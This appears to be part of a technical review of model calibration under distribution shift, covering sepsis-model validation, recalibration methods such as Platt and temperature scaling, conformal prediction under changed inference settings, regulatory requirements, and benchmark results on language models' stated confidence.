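Other recent studies also found that corrections fitted to ordinary data become less reliable when the data changes. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that they worked under mild distortion, but under severe shift they could leave a model worse calibrated than no correction. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that classify satellite images. Temperature scaling fitted to clear images barely changed their ECE under fairly heavy cloud, which was 0.400 before and 0.403 after. Ensembles helped only partly. Replacing the last layer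 with a Gaussian process, a method that models uncertainty explicitly, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy.

### Sepsis models in other hospitals

The performance of models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can vary widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version of the widely used Epic Sepsis Model gave AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. The study recommends that each institution test the model on its own patients.

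These figures measure discrimination, so they do not show whether 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis*, a smaller Dutch study, checked this by testing a model for primary care patients on 440 patients from a teaching hospital. The full model ranked them well, with an AUROC of 0.84, but it underestimated their risk. It predicted about 109 cases of sepsis (25%), and there were 163 (37%), or 1.5 times as many. A doctor could have used the model to decide whom to see first, but a rule such as "send everyone with a risk above 30% to hospital" would probably have missed patients whose real risk was above that level.

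The ratio of 1.5 does not show which kind of shift was responsible. Sepsis may have been more common than in the original data, or the patients may have differed in other ways. Definitions of sepsis can also vary, and the study's two outside datasets used different ones. The ratio also does not show whether the predictions were too low for everyone or only for some patients.

Many sepsis models have had even less outside testing. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of intensive care models, found that fewer than half of the studies reported tests on outside data and that many relied on the same few public databases.

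### How tests of language models differ from use

Language models face the same problem, because test questions often differ from those that users ask. For example, a test may be multiple choice, while users ask open questions. A model that can rule out two of four options and guesses between the other two will be right half the time. Without the options, it has to produce the answer itself and may rarely be right. The method of obtaining confidence may also change, since an open answer has no option letter whose probability could serve as the confidence.

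Test designers often select difficult questions, which can make a model look worse calibrated than it is in use. Suppose a model answers 1,000 user questions, each with a confidence of 0.90, and gets 900 right. If a designer builds a test from the 100 questions it got wrong and 100 that it got right, its accuracy on the test is 50%. The model appears overconfident by 40 percentage points, although it is calibrated on its users' questions. Selecting questions that a different model got wrong has a similar but weaker effect if the two models make some of the same mistakes. ImageNet-A, one of the image sets Minderer and colleagues used, consists of photographs chosen because they are hard for a particular network.

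Leaked test questions can hide overconfidence. Suppose a model's training data included 300 of a test's 1,000 questions and their answers. The model gets all of those right and 70% of the others, for an overall accuracy of 79%. If it reports 79% confidence on every question, it will look calibrated on the test but be overconfident by 9 percentage points on new questions.

Users also give models long documents and tools that a test may not include, so the test may not show how well calibrated a model is when it uses them. A model that answers short questions reliably may overlook an exception on page 80 of a contract, and if its confidence doesn't fall accordingly, it will be too high. With a search tool, a model can look up facts it never learned, so a confidence that was right without the tool may be too low. But the search may also return an outdated page that states a wrong answer clearly,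 and then the confidence may be too high.

Changing the prompt can change a model's confidence even when the question stays the same, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found when they presented answers as if they came from the user. An operator who rewrites the instructions after a calibration test may therefore need to repeat the test.

### Changing the settings after calibration

Operators can also change a language model's probabilities without retraining it. They can change the temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax. If a model gives two options probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 at a temperature of 1, it gives them 0.94 and 0.06 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at a temperature of 2. The preferred option and its chance of being right stay the same, so at most one of these three confidences can be calibrated. Quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely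 to save memory, can also slightly change every probability.

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured how such changes affect conformal prediction, which returns sets of labels that are guaranteed to contain the correct one at a given rate. They tested eight small models on four sets of tasks with fixed answer options, using three levels of numerical precision and four temperatures from 0.5 to 2. They aimed for 90% of the label sets to contain the correct answer.

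In the main experiment, the models ran at the lowest precision and a temperature of 0.5. The researchers calculated the conformal threshold with these settings and, separately, with each of the 11 other combinations of precision and temperature. The table gives the share of sets that contained the correct answer, averaged over the eight models.

| Task set | Same settings | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
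|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia-14 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |

On the fourth task set, which tests whether models can choose actions on a phone, the average effects were within a few points of the target.

The two-option example suggests one reason for the drop. Suppose the threshold is calculated at a temperature of 1, and the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.20. At that temperature, both options are in the set. At a temperature of 0.5, the second option has a probability of only 0.06, so it is excluded even when it is correct. The guarantee fails because the calibration scores and the new scores no longer come from the same procedure, although the questions and the trained model are unchanged.

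The effect varied widely between models. Averaged over the deployed temperatures at the lowest precision, the result for mismatched settings on DBpedia-14 was 0.567 for one model and 0.922 for another. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that a mismatch in either temperature or precision is enough to cause failures, but their averages do not separate the two, because the calibration settings can differ from the deployed one in both. The size of the drop also depends on the range they chose, which includes calibration temperatures four times as high as the deployed one. An operator who keeps the settings fixed can avoid the problem by calibrating with them. If the settings may vary, the operator can use the largest threshold from all 12 combinations, which restored the target in nearly every case but made the sets larger.

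### The case for deliberately shifted tests

A test should still include some atypical cases. Ovadia and colleagues argue that testing a model's uncertainty is most meaningful when the data differ from the training data, because corrections that work well on familiar data can fail after even a mild change. A sample of today's inputs also cannot include images from a scanner that a hospital will buy next year.

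A dataset may also contain too few examples of a rare condition to reveal poor calibration under that condition. Suppose one photograph in 200 is foggy, and the classifier reports 0.90 confidence on foggy images but is right on only 60% of them. A representative sample of 1,000 images would contain about five foggy ones, too few to measure the classifier's accuracy on them. With a separate set of 500 foggy images, the standard error would be about 0.02, small enough to show the gap between confidence and accuracy clearly.

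In normal use, foggy images would add at most 0.0015 to the ECE, so the result on a foggy test set is not an estimate of the error there. The choice of shift also matters. Ulmer and colleagues argue that artificial corruption is not a sufficient test for health care, and Roschewitz and colleagues make a similar point about synthetic distortions of images. A foggy test set is useful because fog really occurs, and on a foggy day the 30-point overconfidence would apply to nearly every photograph.

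## How to measure and correct confidence for deployment

Testing a model on cases from its intended use is the surest way to learn whether its confidence will be well calibrated there. Suppose a hospital wants an X-ray classifier to help decide which patients a radiologist sees first. The developer has published an expected calibration error (ECE) but measured it on other patients, so the hospital needs to test the classifier on its own.

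### Choosing and labelling the cases

The hospital first has to decide what counts as one prediction. A patient may have three X-rays, each with its own confidence score, while the radiologist needs one score per patient. Confidence that is calibrated for single images may not be calibrated for whole patients. Language models have the same problem. If an answer makes five claims, each with an independent 0.9 probability of being true, all five will be true only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

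The test cases should be a random sample of real inputs, including those from night shifts and portable scanners. If the classifier is not yet in use, the hospital can run it and record its predictions without showing them to doctors. A chatbot developer can run a pilot with a small group of users, whose questions may be quite different from those the developer would have written.

The people who label the cases should not see the model's predictions. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 100 of 1,000 X-rays, and radiologists who see its predictions accept 40 of those errors as correct. Its measured accuracy is then 94% instead of 90%. If it reports a confidence of 0.94 on every X-ray, it looks calibrated when it is overconfident.

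The test also has to use the configuration that the hospital will deploy. For a classifier, this includes the model version, image processing and method of calculating confidence. For a language model, it also includes the prompt, tools, temperature and numerical precision. Doula and Mühlhäuser's experiments showed that changing only the temperature and numerical precision can break the guarantee of conformal prediction.

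If the hospital plans to correct the model's confidence, it needs one set of labelled cases for fitting the correction and another for testing the result. All the X-rays of one patient should go into the same set, because they resemble each other. The hospital should not use the test set until it has chosen a correction. If it tries ten corrections on the test set and keeps the one with the best score, that score will be partly due to luck.

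### How many cases to label

The margin of error for accuracy depends on the number of cases, n. For a 95% interval it is about

1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / n).

If a classifier gets 90 of 100 cases right, the 95% margin of error on its accuracy is 1.96 × 0.03, or about 6 percentage points either way. A classifier that reports 0.90 confidence and gets this result could therefore have a true accuracy of 85%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, so 400 cases give a margin of about 3 points, and about 3,500 give 1 point.

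These numbers apply to each confidence level separately. To get a margin of about 6 points at each of five levels with accuracy near 90%, the hospital needs 100 cases per level, or 500 in total. Very high confidence is harder to check because errors are rare. A model with a 3% error rate has a 5% chance of making no errors in 100 cases, so a perfect score on 100 predictions at 0.99 is only weak evidence that 0.99 is right.

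Related cases also provide less information than independent ones. Suppose the hospital labels ten X-rays from each of 100 patients, and the classifier's correctness on any two X-rays from the same patient has a correlation of 0.3. The usual correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 1,000 X-rays provide about as much information as 270 independent ones. Labelling one X-ray from each of 500 patients would give a better estimate with half as many labels.

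### Keeping rare and costly cases

If newborns make up 2% of a hospital's X-rays, a random sample of 500 will include only about ten. In stratified sampling, the hospital divides its X-rays into groups, called strata, and decides how many to label from each. It could label 300 X-rays of older patients and 200 of newborns. Suppose the classifier gets 276 of the older patients' X-rays right (92%) and 120 of the newborns' (60%).

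The raw accuracy is 396 out of 500, or 79%, which is far too low because newborns make up 40% of the sample. Weighting each group by its real share gives

0.98 × 0.92 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.914.

The margin of error for newborns falls from about 30 points, with a sample of ten, to about 7. The margin for overall accuracy rises from 2.5 points to 3.0 because the hospital has labelled fewer older patients. This trade-off is worthwhile if errors on newborns are especially harmful. The hospital can also define strata by confidence, for example to label more of the predictions just above its planned cut-off.

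### Reweighting an existing test set

Sometimes a developer already has a labelled test set, but with the wrong mix of cases. Importance weighting counts each case more or less according to how common such cases are in use:

weight of an input = P(input in deployment) / P(input in test set).

The photograph classifier was right on 760 of 800 clear test images and 140 of 200 blurred ones. For use at night, with 40% clear images and 60% blurred, each clear image gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, and each blurred image gets 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. The weighted accuracy is

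(0.5 × 760 + 3 × 140) / (0.5 × 800 + 3 × 200) = 800 / 1,000 = 0.80.

This is the accuracy at night, and the developer found it without labelling any new photographs. The same weights work for the ECE and the Brier score.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few cases now count for a lot. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (800 × 0.25 + 200 × 9) = 500.

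As a rule of thumb, the 1,000 weighted images carry about as much information as 500 unweighted ones, which would give a margin of error of 3.5 points. The margin here is about 4 points because most of the weight falls on blurred images, where the classifier's results vary more.

Weighting can fail when the test set has too few cases of a kind that is common in use. With 980 clear and 20 blurred images, for example, each blurred image would get a weight of 30, and the effective sample size would be only 55. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) warns that weighting may not work when the effective sample size is small, and recommends using fewer input features to raise it. If the test set has no cases of some kind, such as infrared photographs, weighting cannot make up for their absence.

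Weighting by input also assumes that only the mix of inputs has changed (covariate shift). If the blurred photographs in use are also darker than those in the test set, and the weights account only for blur, the estimate of 80% will probably be too high.

In most applications, developers have to estimate the weights. One method, used in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020), is to train a second classifier to distinguish test inputs from deployment inputs. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an input a probability d of coming from deployment, the input's estimated weight is d / (1 − d). For example, a probability of 0.75 gives a weight of 3. The method assumes that no weight exceeds a fixed limit.

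Errors in the weights carry over to the result. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) uses weights to recalibrate networks, and cautions that with a very small labelled sample, this can give a worse ECE than ignoring the shift. But estimated weights don't always add error. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) simulated shifts whose mathematical form was known. Estimating the weights from a separate sample of old inputs always made the results more variable than using the true weights. When the weights were estimated from the calibration inputs themselves and an equal number of new unlabelled inputs, the results were no more variable than with the true weights, and with four times as many new inputs they were less variable. Real shifts rarely have a known form, so this result can help in choosing which inputs to estimate the weights from, but it doesn't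 guarantee accuracy.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods estimate a model's accuracy in deployment using only unlabelled inputs. The simplest uses the model's average confidence as the estimate, which is correct if the model is calibrated on those inputs. For the photograph classifier, this estimate is 90% for any mix of photographs, but its accuracy on the users' photographs is 80%. Developers can't use this method to check calibration because it assumes the model is calibrated.

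*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes average thresholded confidence, which estimates a model's accuracy on unlabelled deployment data and does not require calibrated confidence. Suppose a model is right on 90% of 1,000 labelled test cases. The method finds the confidence threshold that 90% of these cases exceed, say 0.62. If 78% of the unlabelled deployment cases exceed the same threshold, it estimates the accuracy in deployment at 78%. In tests on image and text data with many kinds of shift, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

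This works only if the share of cases above the old threshold still matches accuracy on the new data. The two would no longer match if the model made new errors with high confidence. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (2024) relies on a similar assumption, that most errors occur at low confidence. It therefore treats the model's high-confidence predictions as correct and gives the other cases random labels. A calibration test is partly meant to check whether that assumption holds in deployment.

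Garg and colleagues prove that every such method depends on an assumption about the shift, because the same unlabelled data can be consistent with different accuracies. For example, suppose a model predicts disease whenever an X-ray contains a shadow. In the test data, 450 of 500 patients with the disease have a shadow, as do 150 of 500 patients without the disease, so the model is right 80% of the time. Shadows appear in 60% of the test X-rays but only 40% of those from a new clinic.

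If this is covariate shift, a shadow still means a 75% chance of disease, and no shadow still means an 87.5% chance of no disease. The model's accuracy is then 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.875, or 82.5%. If it is label shift, where the disease is rarer but looks the same, one patient in six has the disease and the accuracy is 73%. Accuracy therefore rises under covariate shift and falls under label shift, and we cannot tell from the unlabelled X-rays which shift has occurred. A few dozen labelled X-rays could suggest which, because 75% of patients with a shadow would have the disease under covariate shift, but only 37.5% under label shift.

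Label-free estimates are therefore best used to flag when new cases need labeling. Even a correct estimate of overall accuracy does not show whether the model is calibrated at each confidence level.

### Late and missing outcomes

Outcomes can take months to arrive, and the first to arrive are often not typical. Suppose a model predicts with 0.90 confidence that each of 1,000 borrowers will repay a loan within a year, and 100 of them default, spread evenly over the year. After three months the lender knows of 25 defaults. If no one has finished repaying, the model is wrong on every loan with a known outcome. Counting the other 975 loans as repaid would make the model seem right 97.5% of the time. A fair test has to wait until every loan in the sample is a year old, so it can only include people who borrowed at least a year earlier.

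Other outcomes are never observed, and the reason may be related to the prediction. A lender does not learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. A hospital may do follow-up scans only on patients who get worse. Suppose a classifier predicts "no pneumonia" for 1,000 patients with a confidence of 0.95, and 950 of them do not have it. Doctors scan 40 of the 50 patients who have pneumonia and 60 of the 950 who do not. The classifier was right about only 60 of the 100 scanned patients, so it looks badly overconfident even though it is perfectly calibrated on all 1,000.

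The hospital could fix this by also scanning a random 100 of the 900 patients who would not normally get a scan. Each would represent nine patients. The classifier would be right on about 99 of them, so the estimate for all 1,000 patients would be (60 + 9 × 99) / 1,000, or about 95%. The extra scans have costs and risks, and a lender with the same problem might be reluctant to approve applicants at random. Without such a sample, the hospital would have to make an assumption about the unscanned patients that its data could not confirm.

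Predictions can also change the outcomes. If a sepsis warning leads a doctor to give antibiotics early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the warning then counts as a false alarm. A useful model can therefore look overconfident. Data collected while the model ran in the background, before doctors saw its warnings, avoid this problem but become outdated.

### Monitoring and when to repeat the test

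Once a model is in use, its operator can monitor inputs and confidence without labels. The photograph classifier's confidence would stay at 0.90 however many images were blurred, but a simple measure of sharpness would show that the share of blurred images had changed. Concept shift does not change the inputs, so the operator also needs a regular supply of labelled cases to detect it.

*Measure*, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to its AI Risk Management Framework, suggests setting alerts for when new inputs or predictions differ from those in earlier tests, and checking outputs against true outcomes as these become available.

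If an operator labels 100 random cases a week and the model's accuracy is 90%, the weekly figure will usually fall between 84% and 96%. A sudden fall to 75% would stand out, but a slow fall to 87% would not. After 12 weeks, the operator has 1,200 cases and a margin of error of 1.7 points, which is small enough to detect the slow fall. It therefore makes sense to check both weekly and quarterly figures. The operator should compare accuracy with confidence in each period, because a model whose accuracy and confidence fall together may still be calibrated.

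Changes that call for a new test straight away include a new model version, a different prompt or numerical precision, a new scanner, a new group of users and a new way of defining or recording outcomes. A new version of a commercial language model is easy to miss if the provider updates it under the same name. NIST also encourages organisations to recheck accuracy at an interval that suits the system's purpose.

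### Platt scaling, isotonic regression and temperature scaling

If a model ranks cases well but its confidence is too high or too low, recalibration may be enough to correct the confidence. The developer leaves the model unchanged and uses labelled cases not used in training to fit a function that converts the model's scores into better probabilities.

Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999, fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

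p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b))),

where s is the model's score, such as the difference between two logits. The developer chooses the a and b that give the lowest log loss on the labelled cases. With a = 1 and b = 0, a score of 3 gives a probability of 0.95. With a = 0.7 and b = −0.4, it gives 0.85. The base-rate correction for the clinic where 5% of patients have the disease is a special case, with a = 1 and b = ln(1/19), or −2.94. Changing b moves every score in the same direction, so it can change the predicted label.

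Temperature scaling has only one parameter, τ, and works for any number of labels. As Wang explains, it is a simplified form of Platt scaling that divides every logit by τ before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(gᵢ / τ) / (exp(g₁ / τ) + … + exp(gₖ / τ)).

Suppose there are two labels and the logit of the predicted one is higher by 3. The confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−3)), or 0.95. Dividing the logits by τ = 1.5 reduces the difference to 2 and the confidence to 0.88. The predicted label stays the same, because dividing by a positive number does not change which logit is highest. The developer again chooses the τ with the lowest log loss. If all the labelled cases had a logit difference of 3 and the model was right on 88% of them, the best τ would be about 1.5.

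Isotonic regression, which also underlies Venn-Abers prediction, sorts the labelled cases by score and finds the probabilities m₁, m₂ and so on that minimise

(y₁ − m₁)² + (y₂ − m₂)² + …, subject to m₁ ≤ m₂ ≤ …,

where y is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Whenever a group with higher scores has lower accuracy than the one before it, the method merges them.

| Confidence | Correct | Accuracy | After isotonic regression |
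|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 50 of 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 72 of 100 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 66 of 100 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 88 of 100 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The group at 0.80 was less accurate than the group at 0.70, so both get a new confidence of 0.69, their combined accuracy (138 out of 200). On these 400 cases, the new confidence equals accuracy at every level, so the ECE is 0. This would happen with any data used to fit the correction, even if the steps were mostly noise, so testing the correction requires separate cases.

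The choice of method depends largely on how much labelled data there is. Temperature scaling needs the least, but it moves every confidence in the same direction. If a two-label model is right 80% of the time both when it reports 0.9 and when it reports 0.7, any τ that improves one figure makes the other worse. Platt scaling and isotonic regression could set both to 0.80. Isotonic regression can fit almost any pattern of errors, but with few cases it also fits chance variation, and it can return probabilities of exactly 0 or 1.

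None of the three can distinguish clear photographs from blurred ones that have the same scores. Each would lower the confidence from 0.90 to about 0.80 for both kinds if it were fitted to labelled photographs from the new mix.

### A correction that worked on matched data and failed on new problems

Language model developers often lack labels even for the correction set. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) replaces labels with agreement between two answers. The model answers each question in the correction set twice, and the researchers record a 1 if the answers agree and a 0 if they do not. One such result is weak evidence about a single question, but if the two answers agree on 70% of the questions with a similar token probability, the average self-consistency of those answers is about 0.70. The researchers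 use isotonic regression to convert token probabilities into these agreement rates, so the deployed model needs to answer each question only once.

They tested nine open reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, and six of the models on three sets of general questions. In each case they fitted the correction on 400 questions and tested it on 600. They also tried a learned score, from a probe on the model's activations that predicts whether a second answer will agree, and applied the same isotonic step to it. The table gives the average ECE.

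| Correction and test data | Raw token probability | Recalibrated token probability | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source, all tasks | 0.197 | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| Same source, mathematics only | 0.102 | 0.045 | 0.046 |
| Different languages | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| Different sets of general questions | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 |
| Different sets of mathematics problems | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 |

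When the correction and test questions came from the same source, recalibrated token probability had the lowest ECE of the three, not far above the 0.051 the researchers got with correct labels. It still helped when the language or the set of general questions changed. But when they fitted it on one set of mathematics problems and tested it on the other, its ECE was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of the raw probabilities. Zollo and colleagues suggest that the relation between token probability and agreement differs between datasets. The learned score held up better, but in mathematics it was only slightly better than raw probability.

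The correction failed on average across nine models and only two directions of transfer, so it may still work for some models or other changes of problems. But developers cannot assume that a correction is harmless when the data change, so the test on deployment cases should compare corrected and uncorrected confidence.

Even with matched data, the method's mathematical guarantee covers agreement between answers, not correctness. If answers with a confidence of 0.80 agree with a second answer 80% of the time but are right only 65% of the time, the guarantee holds even though the model is overconfident by 15 points. This can happen when a model repeats the same errors. The guarantee is also loose for small samples, because halving the error bound takes more than 64 times as many questions.

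### What NIST and the EU AI Act require

In Measure 2.3 of its voluntary framework, NIST asks organisations to demonstrate performance for "conditions similar to deployment setting(s)" and to document the measures they use. NIST's suggestions include testing under expected conditions before deployment, and measuring false positive and false negative rates against true outcomes in the deployment setting. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a guide by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), also lists under Measure 2.3 the advice to document differences between the test and deployment settings. Measure 2.3 does not mention calibration, but NIST is updating the framework, so this may change.

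The EU AI Act is binding, but its accuracy requirements do not apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Article 15* requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used. Under *Recital 74*, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. According to the law firm CMS, Article 10 sets quality criteria, including relevance, for training, validation and testing data.

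These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

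Article 15 does not mention calibration either. A provider could declare an ECE or a Brier score among its metrics, but the article does not require it to. If a provider declares only the share of correct predictions, users cannot tell whether predictions made with a confidence of 0.90 are correct about 90% of the time. The forthcoming standards could require more than the article does.

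## How well calibrated current language models are

Tests from 2026 found some language models slightly underconfident and others overconfident by 15 percentage points or more. The same model can look well calibrated on one test and badly overconfident on another. Researchers have blamed several steps in how developers train and test the models.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

Developers build a language model in two stages. Pretraining produces the base model, which can only continue text. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and answer questions, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses.

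OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. The base model was well calibrated, but the post-trained model's confidence matched its accuracy much less closely. The average score on multiple-choice questions from a set of exams hardly changed, at 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% for the post-trained model.

GPT-4 was much better calibrated than GPT-3.5. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested both models on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, using the probability of the chosen option as confidence. On questions where GPT-4's average confidence was 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar confidence.

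### Proposed causes of overconfidence

Pretraining favours calibration because it minimises log loss. Suppose a base model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.9 on a group of two-option questions, but is right on only 70% of them. Lowering the probability to 0.7 would reduce its average loss from 0.76 to 0.61. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a model's total probability for the texts it rates above a certain threshold is too high or too low, rescaling those probabilities would reduce the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. They note that getting this total right is a weaker condition than having a low expected calibration error (ECE), because it checks only one threshold.

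A calibrated base model can still make many mistakes. According to the same paper, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A post-trained model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know".

One suspected cause of overconfidence is preference training, in which people compare responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so models learn to sound confident even when they are uncertain. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* provides some evidence that preference training affects calibration. It compared three versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model: the base model, one trained on example responses, and one that also had preference training. The third was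 significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

This comparison covers one family of models, and it does not show that people's preference for confident answers was responsible. The paper offers a mathematical explanation. Pretraining and training on example responses both use a proper scoring rule, but this form of preference training does not, so it does not reward the model for keeping its probabilities accurate.

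Post-training sometimes improves calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that answer questions about images, before and after fine-tuning, and found that calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened on. Tao and colleagues also found that Qwen3 models were better calibrated after further training. "Post-training" covers many procedures, so evidence is more useful when it isolates one of them.

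Finlay and colleagues measured calibration before and after a common type of training for reasoning models, which rewards only a correct final answer. They used two models that already stated a confidence with each answer. In the larger, 30-billion-parameter model, expected calibration error rose from 0.14 to 0.16 on mathematics problems like those used in training, and from 0.30 to 0.42 on general-knowledge questions. Because the reward ignored the stated confidence, training did not penalize the model for stating high confidence in every answer. This is the most direct evidence for any of the proposed causes, although both models came from the same company.

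Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers try to do well on. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" scores 0. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed score answers this way. Developers who select models by such scores will therefore favour models that guess.

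The incentive is real, but its effect on confidence is less certain. Vempala, a co-author of the research, describes it as "entirely theoretical" in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The argument also has a gap if it is meant to explain miscalibration, because a model could guess on every question, state 10% confidence in each wild guess, and still be calibrated without losing points on the tests. The theory is a better explanation of why models answer when they should abstain than of why they state 98% confidence when they are right 80% of the time.

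As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper gives 2, but its formula gives 3). A model with an 80% chance of being right then expects 0.2 points from answering, and one with a 60% chance expects to lose 0.6.

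Overconfidence can also come from training for too long on the same examples, as with the image classifiers discussed earlier. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice science questions and measured its ECE on separate questions during training. The ECE reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. They found the same pattern in two image classifiers.

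### ConfidenceBench: stated confidence on 200 questions

In ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 commercial models on 200 four-option questions that they wrote and kept private. The questions fall into four equal groups: spatial puzzles, calculations, exact words from well-known books, and "unknowable" facts such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The models answered every question three times, stating a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. One human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute per question.

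The table shows some of the results. The fourth column gives the Brier score a model would have got by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence, calculated from the second column.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
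| Human volunteer | 0.705 | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.766 | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.578 | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro before rounding. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more questions correctly, but Opus's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Opus was underconfident in all four groups of questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score. Its stated confidence was either about 25% or between 80% and 100% on nearly every question, and it was severely overconfident on the spatial puzzles and the words from books.

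ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out that five models scored worse than 0.1875, which is the expected Brier score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. This sounds worse than it is. A perfectly calibrated model that was right 58% of the time and always said so would score 0.244, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. Constant confidence is a fairer standard, and only Flash-Lite did much worse than that.

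The small differences in ECE between the best models mean little. By chance alone, a perfectly calibrated model with 80% accuracy would have an ECE of about 0.07 on 200 questions spread evenly over ten bins. The figure would be lower if many of its answers had confidence near 1. The results for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 are therefore compatible with good calibration, but Flash-Lite's ECE of 0.344 is not.

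Larger models had better Brier scores than smaller ones from the same generation. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at the low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard setting, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at the high setting.

ConfidenceBench does not closely resemble ordinary use. Few users offer a model four options, and a quarter of the questions cover things the models could hardly have learned. The prompt also defined a confidence of 25 as a random guess, which gave the models a natural figure to state when they did not know the answer. On the unknowable questions, they often stated 25 even though more than 25% of their guesses were correct. The questions are kept private, however, so the models should not have seen the answers in training.

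### Agents that search through documents

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six models on a more realistic task. The models worked as agents, which could take many steps and use tools to search and read files. They answered 41 questions about invented financial documents, such as which version of a fund's rules was in force on the date of a meeting. The questions were designed to require two to five linked look-ups. Each agent answered every question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the full collection, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100.

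When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but 83% of the answers were right. The next table covers the full collection. Its first three columns of figures include only answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more. The ECE includes all answers with a numerical confidence and is calculated from the four confidence ranges that Sánchez reports.

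| Model | Answers at 90% or more | Average confidence | Correct | ECE, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 118 | 98% | 81% | 0.19 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81 | 94% | 89% | 0.10 |
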